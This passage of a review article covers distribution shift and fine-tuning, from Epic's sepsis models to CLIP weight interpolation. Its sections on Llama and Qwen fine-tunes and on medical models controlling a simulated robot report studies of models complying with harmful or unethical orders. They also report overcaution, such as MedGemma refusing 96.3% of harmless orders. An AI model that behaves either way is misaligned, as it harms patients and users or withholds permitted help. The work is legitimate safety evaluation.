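Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, performed almost as well in independent evaluations as at Epic's own sites. Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUC of 0.79 for the independent evaluations, compared with 0.80 for Epic's. The company's End-of-Life Care Index did worse, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.89. Performance varied widely between sites for every model they pooled, so even the Deterioration Index needs local testing.

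In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can refit it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had refitted it before use.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
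|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The AUCs are much better than the first version's, but they don't show how much the appropriate alert threshold varies between hospitals. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases. The AUCs also leave out the patients counted in the last column, who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. Google's first Thai test similarly excluded photographs too poor to grade.

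The AUCs are also calculated per hospital stay, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time.

Alerts can also change the data used to judge them. The study counted patients as septic partly based on orders for antibiotics and cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the model looks more accurate than it is. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version and their sepsis rates did not change.

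The first version ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The best score was as good as any Epic had reported for it, and the worst was close to the 2021 Michigan result. The second version scored higher everywhere, but refitting may not be the reason. Epic had also changed the type of model and, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes, trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how the new version would perform without refitting, since no hospital in the study used it that way.

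### Public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen

Anyone can publish a fine-tuned language model on Hugging Face, a model-hosting website, and a company can download it without knowing how its author trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared some of these fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned models in the same families, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained as assistants. The comparison was meant to provide a baseline for the paper's own safety patch.

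They used prompts from 15 public benchmarks, which they sorted into four groups: harmful requests, requests for help with cyberattacks, harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each group has a score out of 100, and higher is always better, so a model that complies with 40% of harmful requests scores 60 on that group. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

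Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, 4.8 on cyberattacks and 9.5 on general ability. They gained 2.6 points on harmless requests, meaning that they refused slightly fewer of them. The table compares each derivative with Meta's instruction-tuned model, giving the change in score and how far one weight matrix in the middle of the network differs.

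| Derivative | Purpose | Difference in weights | Safety | Cyberattacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Model from before instruction tuning | 18.3% | −17.5 | −34.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | 18.3% | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 1.3% | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | 18.3% | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
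| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 3.8% | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 3.4% | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | 0.9% | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | 2.4% | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |

The average safety loss depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Han and Takahashi hand-picked relatively well-documented models, aiming for variety, and they describe the average as "a study statistic rather than a population degradation rate". The first row is the model from which Meta made the assistant, not a fine-tune of the assistant, and it never had the assistant's safety training. Without it, the average safety loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

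Two other rows may have the same problem. The weights of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct differ from the assistant's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the weights of the model before instruction tuning, while no other derivative differs by more than 3.8%. Both most likely started from that earlier model. If so, they never had Meta's safety training, so fine-tuning could not have removed it. Without all three rows, the average safety loss is only 0.9 points and the score on cyberattacks rises by 5.6, but the loss of general ability is still 7.6 points.

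The sample also includes deliberately altered models. One of them, Abliterated, was meant to have its refusals removed, yet it lost only 1.9 points on safety. Either the alteration mostly failed or these tests are not very sensitive to a loss of refusals, in which case they might also miss an accidental loss.

Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, a slightly larger model, gained an average of 0.7 points in safety, but a coding model lost 13.5 points and a model trained to use software tools gained 18.5. The tool-use model also lost 29.7 points on harmless requests, so much of its apparent safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind. All four refused more harmless requests than Alibaba's own assistant, losing 20.1 points on average. One of them, DynaGuard, is designed to judge whether text breaks a set of rules, and such a model can fail a test of ordinary conversation while doing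 its intended job well.

Han and Takahashi also tested eight derivatives of larger models. The four based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama gained an average of 1.4 points on safety, and the four based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen lost an average of 2.3. Across all four groups, 13 of the 20 derivatives became less safe, and all 20 lost some general ability.

The loss of general ability is the most consistent result, though its size is uncertain for the smallest models. Meta's one-billion-parameter assistant scored 16.9 out of 100. One of the two tests in this group has four options per question, so guessing would earn about 25 on it. A score this low suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer, and some derivatives may have lost points because they got worse at following the answer format. Every model also received the same opening instructions, which may have suited some derivatives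 better than others. The larger assistants scored 36.5 and 51.4, and their derivatives lost 13.4 and 8.5 points on average, so the loss is not confined to models that could barely do the tests.

The scores on cyberattacks are the least reliable. Han and Takahashi checked samples of the majority votes against another AI judge. The two agreed on 95% of general-knowledge answers, 79% of answers to harmful requests, and only 52.5% of cyberattack answers, which is little better than choosing between "refusal" and "accept" at random. No human labeled a sample to determine which was right.

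### Fourteen medical language models

Developers of medical language models usually fine-tune a general model on medical text and questions. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested whether this fine-tuning changes how a model responds to harmful orders. They gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. The robot had eleven skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Each model received 270 orders that violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as orders to ignore an emergency alarm or to show a patient's health records on the room's television. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the principles.

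The models broke them in 54.4% of cases on average, with individual rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. Among models with downloadable weights, newer and larger ones did better, so a simple comparison of medical with general models would partly reflect differences in age and size. To avoid this, Nakao and Takemoto paired each of 14 medical models with its general counterpart.

Seven of the 14 medical models had fewer violations than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

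The average change in safety was near zero, possibly because some medical fine-tuning recipes improve safety and others damage it. The UltraMedical models had fewer violations than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had more. Google's MedGemma did worse than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. With only 14 pairs, several of them from the same developers, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

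A model could avoid every violation by refusing every order, so Nakao and Takemoto wrote a harmless version of each order. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average, and the models with fewer violations did not refuse noticeably more. This makes the violation rates easier to interpret than the safety scores of the Qwen derivatives, some of which refused harmless requests far more often.

The results can still depend on the wording of the prompt. Adding reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of 17 models with high violation rates reduced average violations only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, however, the small MedGemma went from refusing 7.0% of harmless orders to refusing 96.3%, which would make the robot useless. A hospital that tested the model without the reminder and then added one as a precaution would have a very different system from the one it tested.

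The whole study took place in simulation. The researchers used OpenAI models to write the orders, rewrite them and judge the responses, so a bias shared by those models could affect every stage. Such a bias is less of a problem for comparisons within pairs, where both models faced the same orders and judge, than for the absolute rates.

### Unknown training recipes

These studies measure the size and spread of the losses but can rarely explain them, partly because developers often don't publish how they trained a model. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four families of small models from Hugging Face. They narrowed the list with a keyword search, then used a language model to check the remaining descriptions for the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Only 65 descriptions covered all four topics.

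Even a full description may not isolate a cause, since two derivatives can differ in several ways. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training a model to answer clinical questions rewards it for complying and so may weaken its refusals. That is plausible, but UltraMedical's lower violation rates show that such training doesn't always have this effect, and the comparison can't show which part of UltraMedical's training accounts for the difference.

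Zech and colleagues trained their own networks, so they could also vary the training data. They assembled five sets of X-rays from 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

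## Controlled experiments on natural shift

A controlled experiment starts from one pre-trained model, adapts it in several ways and tests every version on the same data, so any difference comes from the adaptation. Zech and colleagues used this approach to vary the mix of patients. The experiments below mostly vary the training method, and most use image classifiers. In these experiments, fine-tuning nearly always raises accuracy on data like the training data, but on some kinds of unfamiliar data it leaves a model less accurate than a lighter method would, or less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. These losses are not a reason to avoid pre-trained models, since Corso and colleagues found that fine-tuning large ones improved their overall reliability score.

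### Feature distortion

A classifier's features are the numbers that reach its last layer. A new task usually needs a new last layer, which starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains what can go wrong when training then changes the last layer and the features at once.

The last layer starts out random, so the early errors are large. Training reduces them by updating both the last layer and the features. Because these updates come only from training images, they change the features those images use and leave others roughly as they were. The last layer's weights then adapt to the changed features, so they no longer fit the unchanged features that an unfamiliar image partly relies on.

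A simple linear model makes this exact. Let $B$ turn an input $x$ into features and let the last layer $v$ turn the features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. For a true answer $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$-2\,(y - v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top$$

Because of the final $x^\top$, training never changes how $B$ treats a direction at right angles to all the training inputs.

Suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is their sum. Pre-training has found the ideal feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The last layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which should be 1 but starts at 0. In every training example $x_2$ is 0, so fine-tuning stops when $v b_1 = 1$. If the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends with $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The model is then correct on all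 the training data, but $b_2$ is still 1, so when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Linear probing, which trains only $v$, would have reached $v = 1$ and been correct on every input.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are good and the shifted data vary in directions that the training data do not cover, full fine-tuning has some error on the shifted data throughout training, so training more slowly or stopping sooner would not solve the problem. In the same setting, linear probing does far better on the shifted data as the features approach perfection. If the features are flawed, however, full fine-tuning fits the familiar data better than linear probing does, because it can correct the features.

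### Training the last layer first

The remedy is to train the last layer alone until it fits, then train the whole network. By the time the features start training, the last layer is nearly right, so the errors are small and the features change little. In the example above, $v$ reaches 1 in the first stage, leaving nothing to correct in the second. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this works covers only perfect features, so the evidence that it works in practice comes from experiments.

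In ten tests, the categories stayed the same but the images changed between training and testing. One model learned from satellite pictures of North America and then classified places in Africa and Europe. Another learned to recognize bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and was then tested on brown bears and polar bears. Four tests used models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories.

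| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three tests account for most of linear probing's seven-point lead over full fine-tuning. In one, the model trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. The other two were ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. On the remaining seven tests, linear probing led by an average of only 1.2 points. The sketch result may also have a cause other than distribution shift. Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing even on new sketches, possibly because the training set was small.

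On the satellite pictures, which are the closest of the ten to a real deployment, training the last layer first scored 36.8% on the new continents, compared with 32.0% for full fine-tuning. But on North America it was less accurate than full fine-tuning, at 51.8% compared with 56.5%.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the features behaved as their theory predicts. For the animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on shifted ones. Training the last layer first cut both distances to about a twentieth. As predicted, full fine-tuning moved the features farther on familiar images, but only 13% farther, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from mismatched features. The results supported the prediction about early stopping more clearly. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose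 the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and linear probing 67.1%.

Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing when either of the theory's conditions failed. With a weaker pre-trained model, it scored 71% on the shifted animal pictures, against 66% for linear probing. It scored 92.3% against 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had built to resemble the original data as closely as possible.

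Li and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Linear probing had the lowest shift robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%), though the methods other than linear probing differed little. Accuracy on shifted data mostly tracked ordinary accuracy. The rankings may differ because Li and colleagues' pre-trained features suited the tasks less well, but neither study tested the other's models.

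Training only the last layer is also just one way to keep the pre-trained features. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) adapted networks that approximate solutions to the equations of physics. Updating just the last layer and the layers that rescale internal signals, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a network from scratch, and in three of four comparisons it was worse. Freezing every pre-trained weight and adding small trainable modules worked much better. In one comparison, the modules added 5% more parameters and reached an error of 0.0412, close to full fine-tuning's 0.0387.

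### Effective robustness

A model that becomes more accurate in general usually becomes more accurate on shifted data too. Effective robustness is the part of a model's accuracy on shifted data that its accuracy on familiar data does not predict:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted through the results of many ordinary models. For ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by ImageNet's original procedure, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give this fit:

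$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(x) - 0.4896, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, can serve as an example because it can classify ImageNet pictures before anyone fine-tunes it. It compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and chooses the closest match. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured a large version of CLIP at 76.6% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.766 is 1.186. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.604, which converts back to 64.7%.

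| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Measured on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 64.7% | 70.5% | +5.8 points |
| After full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.8% | −0.1 points |

Fine-tuning made CLIP 6.3 points more accurate on the shifted photographs in this test but removed all of its effective robustness. A fall in effective robustness means that a model has lost an advantage over ordinary models with the same accuracy on familiar data, but the model has not necessarily become worse at anything.

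Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks that Google had pre-trained on up to 300 million images, along with smaller public networks, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. It rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Networks trained from scratch never had a significant amount. Larger and more varied pre-training data gave a higher peak.

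Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks would keep it but give up accuracy, so the researchers looked for a way to have both. They tested whether the network loses robustness because it forgets its pre-training. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on a smaller set of images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images back into the training kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network's effective robustness was no higher than without them. Forgetting is therefore not the whole explanation, at least if ImageNet accuracy is a fair measure of what the network retains from pre-training. The other methods they tried also failed to keep both robustness and accuracy.

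### Weight interpolation

Wortsman and colleagues found a way to keep much of the advantage at high accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP as usual, then averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$w = (1-a)\,w_{\text{pretrained}} + a\,w_{\text{finetuned}}$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the original model and $a = 1$ the fine-tuned one. The shifted column below is an average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

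| $a$ | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.40 | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.50 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.60 | 87.1% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 86.2% | 68.6% |

Mixing raises accuracy from 86.2% to at most 87.1% on ImageNet and from 68.6% to at most 77.4% on the shifted sets. No single model achieves both, because ImageNet accuracy peaks at $a$ of about 0.6 and shifted accuracy at about 0.35. Choosing those values also required the test results. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for developers with no better information, which still gains 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on the shifted sets. The mixed model scores 79.5% on ImageNetV2, where the fit above predicts 77.7%, so it has recovered 1.8 of the 5.8 points of effective robustness.

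Interpolation adds no computation per prediction because the developer does the averaging once, before deployment, and gets a single network of the original size. An ordinary ensemble runs two networks on every image and combines their outputs. Trying another value of $a$ requires another round of testing but no more training.

It is less obvious why averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works. When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that in this case the fine-tuned model tends to be more confident on ImageNet and the original on shifted images, so each has more influence where it is more accurate. When all the layers have changed, averaging the weights is no longer equivalent to averaging the outputs. Averaging networks that started from different random weights usually produces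 a model that performs no better than chance. Fine-tuning seems to stay close enough to the pre-trained weights that accuracy remains high along the line between the two models, but why this happens is still an open question.

The method can fail in several ways:

- The pre-trained model may have no working classifier for the task, in which case one end of the line is useless. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) handled such models by training a last layer first, then interpolating between that model and one that had gone on to full fine-tuning.
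- The models may have learned from data that are too different. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) trained networks on satellite images taken at different wavelengths of light. Averaging them could cost up to 15% in accuracy, even when the usual test suggested that the networks were compatible.
- A network also stores running statistics about its internal signals, which are not weights. For an object detector, *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports that interpolating the weights alone recovered 6.28 and 2.74 points of what narrow fine-tuning had cost, and warns developers to expect less from this than from the paper's fuller method.

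Wortsman and colleagues also found that interpolation made the choice of learning rate matter much less. The learning rate controls the size of each training step. Without interpolation, two CLIP models fine-tuned with different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. A developer who tested only on familiar data could easily pick the worse model without noticing.

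### Soup-Adapters and TRACER

Later methods try to get similar benefits with less data or by changing the training itself. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, studied the case where developers have only a few labeled images per category, too few to choose good training settings. The method freezes CLIP, trains several adapters (small networks that adjust CLIP's features) with randomly chosen settings, and averages their outputs. Because each adapter has just two layers, stacking their weights side by side produces one wider adapter that gives exactly the same average, so prediction requires only that adapter.

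One comparison for CLIP used four labeled images per category and six adapters. For the largest model, the results were as follows.

| Test set | CLIP without an adapter | Average single adapter | Soup-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Sketches | 61.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 75.3% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |

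The Soup-Adapter beat the average single adapter on every set, but it beat CLIP without an adapter only on ImageNet and its near-copy, ImageNetV2. Over the four shifted sets it averaged 74.4%, against 74.6% for CLIP alone, so it recovered most of the accuracy that a single adapter loses but did not make CLIP more robust. A developer can turn down the adapter's influence after training, and Roschkowski found that Soup-Adapters are less sensitive to this setting than single adapters.

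*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second copy of the model, called the teacher, during fine-tuning and penalizes the model for producing features and image-caption comparisons that differ from the teacher's. Earlier methods often used a teacher that followed the model's recent weights. By the end of training, such a teacher is almost identical to the model, so the penalty fades. TRACER's teacher averages the model's weights over the whole training run, counting the start and end more heavily, so it always retains some of the pre-trained model.

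A small experiment illustrates the penalty's purpose. The researchers pre-trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose color nearly always indicated the correct label. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on color, and its accuracy on the original digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%. With a moving-average teacher, accuracy fell by only 0.1%. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained had used a similar shortcut by identifying the hospital instead of the disease.

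The main test fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet and repeated each run three times with different random seeds. These are some of the results on four shifted sets, excluding ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first | 82.1% | 59.4% |
| Model Stock, which averages weights | 84.1% | 62.4% |
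| CaRot, which uses a recent-weights teacher | 83.2% | 64.0% |
| TRACER | 82.8% | 65.5% |

TRACER also kept the model's calibration. Its average expected calibration error over five shifted sets was 0.073, almost the same as the untuned model's 0.074, compared with 0.147 for the method that trains the last layer first. TRACER took 38% more training time than ordinary fine-tuning.

TRACER's benefit depends on the network. For a larger CLIP model, it raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 70.9% before fine-tuning to 75.3%. For CLIP's version of ResNet-50, an older design, it raised accuracy from 42.5% to 42.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning scored less than a percentage point lower. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues limit their claims to models like CLIP and to the standard tests.

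The TRACER paper's main tables leave out the simplest alternative, interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on the same mid-sized architecture five years earlier. With the two sets of weights averaged equally ($a = 0.5$), it scored 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged 63.0% on the five shifted sets, while TRACER scored 82.8% and 64.1%. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently, but it suggests that TRACER gains about one point over a method that needs only a few lines of code and no extra training.

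### Language models and changes over time

There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. The closest recent test is *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studied reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The training labels came from a weaker model, to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

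With LoRA, interpolation shrinks the learned correction, so the weights become $W_0 + aBA$. For a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a set of judgments about helpfulness, $a = 0.75$ helped partially. Moving the weights further toward the pre-trained model made performance substantially worse on both the training collection and the new one. The pattern was stronger for Qwen and for a Llama model trained on judgments about harmlessness. Stopping training early or using a smaller LoRA correction also performed worse than the paper's own method.

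This is the opposite of the CLIP result, where the original weights helped. The likely reason is that CLIP could already classify ImageNet pictures, whereas a pre-trained language model has not learned to score answers. If so, interpolation should work better for language models when both models being interpolated can do the task.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) fits this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned language models on worked solutions and interpolated between the weights of early and late versions from the same training run. The early versions gave more varied answers, and the late ones were more often right on the first attempt. The interpolated models kept both strengths and were more likely than the late versions to solve a competition problem at least once in many attempts. But the researchers trained the models on reasoning and tested them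 on mathematics, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would perform on a different kind of work.

The most realistic of these studies of change over time is again about images. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) followed models that identify animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras. As new pictures accumulated, the researchers adapted the models again and tested them on the next period. The most recently adapted model was not always the best for that period. Interpolation and better model selection could recover much of the lost accuracy, but the researchers chose the settings using labels from the future, which would not be available in deployment.

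That may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Losing the name before the box* tested a mixing value chosen without using the setting it was evaluated on. The detector improved every time, and scored within 0.25 points of what it would have achieved with the best value chosen in hindsight.

### How closely the tests resemble deployment

Among the five shifted versions of ImageNet, those with the most unusual images show the largest losses from fine-tuning and the largest recoveries from interpolation. In the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, fine-tuning the large CLIP model cut its accuracy from 89.0% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R and from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A. Few deployed classifiers have to recognize artworks and sculptures like those in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A contains only photographs that another network had misclassified. CLIP also had an advantage on artworks, since the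 web has many captioned examples. But Wortsman and colleagues measured an even larger loss on YTBB-Robust, a test made from video frames, where fine-tuning cut the score from 95.8% to 66.5% and interpolation with $a = 0.5$ brought it back to 89.7%.

Results differ on specialized tasks. Wortsman and colleagues also tested CLIP on satellite images from later years and other regions, and on wildlife images from cameras in new locations. The wildlife score, macro F1, accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally.

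| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Interpolated, $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, familiar | 28.0% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Satellite pictures, worst new region | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Wildlife, familiar cameras | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

On these tasks, fine-tuning roughly doubled performance on the shifted data, because the original model could barely do them. The fine-tuned models still did much worse in new places than in familiar ones, and interpolation closed only part of that gap. Classifying lymph-node tissue is probably more like these tasks than like ImageNet. Developers of such a classifier can't realistically leave the model untuned, so the useful comparison for them is between ways of fine-tuning.

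The tests also mostly change how things look, not how common they are. In their chest X-ray experiments, Zech and colleagues made a network worse at reading X-rays from Indiana by changing only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. A method could do well on all five ImageNet sets and still give no protection against that kind of failure.

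## Controlled experiments on attack and on the loss of safety training

An image classifier usually can't do its task until someone fine-tunes it, so attack experiments compare stages and methods of fine-tuning. A chat assistant already refuses harmful requests before a customer trains it further, so researchers can measure how many of those refusals the customer's training removes. Both kinds of experiment have found large losses in some settings. Their size depends on the training method and, for language models, partly on chance.

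### Image classifiers under attack

Li and colleagues tracked 231 image models during fine-tuning. All began as the same network, pre-trained on 14 million pictures. The researchers adapted it by full fine-tuning, linear probing or one of five parameter-efficient methods, using six datasets. On five of the datasets, they paused training repeatedly, every 50 steps at first, to attack the model with projected gradient descent.

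On Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, four of the methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The attack was weak, since it could change each pixel by only 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. None of the models had gone through adversarial training, so the experiment compares stages of an undefended model, which would be unsafe to expose to an attacker at any stage.

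Accuracy under attack declined more steeply on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories that the pre-trained network already knew, it stayed fairly stable while ordinary accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256 and on sets of bird species and dog breeds, it dropped sharply while ordinary accuracy gained its last ten points. Li and colleagues suggest that telling similar species apart forces a network to rely on fine details, which an attacker can easily alter. That is plausible, but they did not examine which details the networks used.

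Accuracy on shifted data followed a different pattern from robustness to attack. On the sixth dataset, where each model was trained on one style of picture and tested on others, accuracy on the other styles rose along with ordinary accuracy, leveled off at a lower value, and fell only slightly at the end. This doesn't conflict with the decline in effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues found, because effective robustness is measured relative to other models. But a test on shifted pictures would not have revealed the growing weakness to attack.

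To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against its accuracy under attack at every stage of training. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and calculated the area these enclosed. A larger area means a better trade-off between the two measures.

| Method | Share of weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
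| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Compacter is a compressed kind of adapter, and IA³ learns numbers that rescale the network's internal signals. The paper recommends BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. But Compacter leads BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three complex tasks, and the paper does not estimate how much the figures vary between runs. BitFit was best or within 0.01 of the best on all five datasets and beat LoRA on every one. These areas do not support the paper's conclusion that LoRA and Compacter both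 balance accuracy and robustness better than BitFit.

### A toy model with a faulty step

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that fine-tuning more weights makes a classifier more vulnerable. The correct label $y$ is either +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature that closely tracks the label and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. When $\eta$ is small, each weak feature is only weakly correlated with the label, and a small change can make it indicate the opposite label. The pre-trained classifier gives the strong feature zero weight and each weak feature a weight of $1/d$, then predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to the weight of each of $k$ weak features.

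The paper gives the distribution of the total, multiplied by the correct label, as

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{d+k}{d}\,\eta,\ \frac{d+k}{d^2}\right)$$

For the classifier to be right 99% of the time, the mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which requires $\eta \ge 2.33/\sqrt{d+k}$. By this formula, training more weights lets the classifier reach 99% with weaker features, which makes it easier to attack.

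The mistake is in the variance. A feature with weight $2/d$ contributes $4/d^2$, but the paper counts only $2/d^2$, as if the second $1/d$ applied to a new, independent copy of the feature. The correct variance is $(d+3k)/d^2$, so the requirement becomes

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

With 100 weak features, the two formulas give these results:

| Weights changed, $k$ | Smallest $\eta$, paper's formula | Smallest $\eta$, corrected |
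|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 33 | 0.202 | 0.247 |
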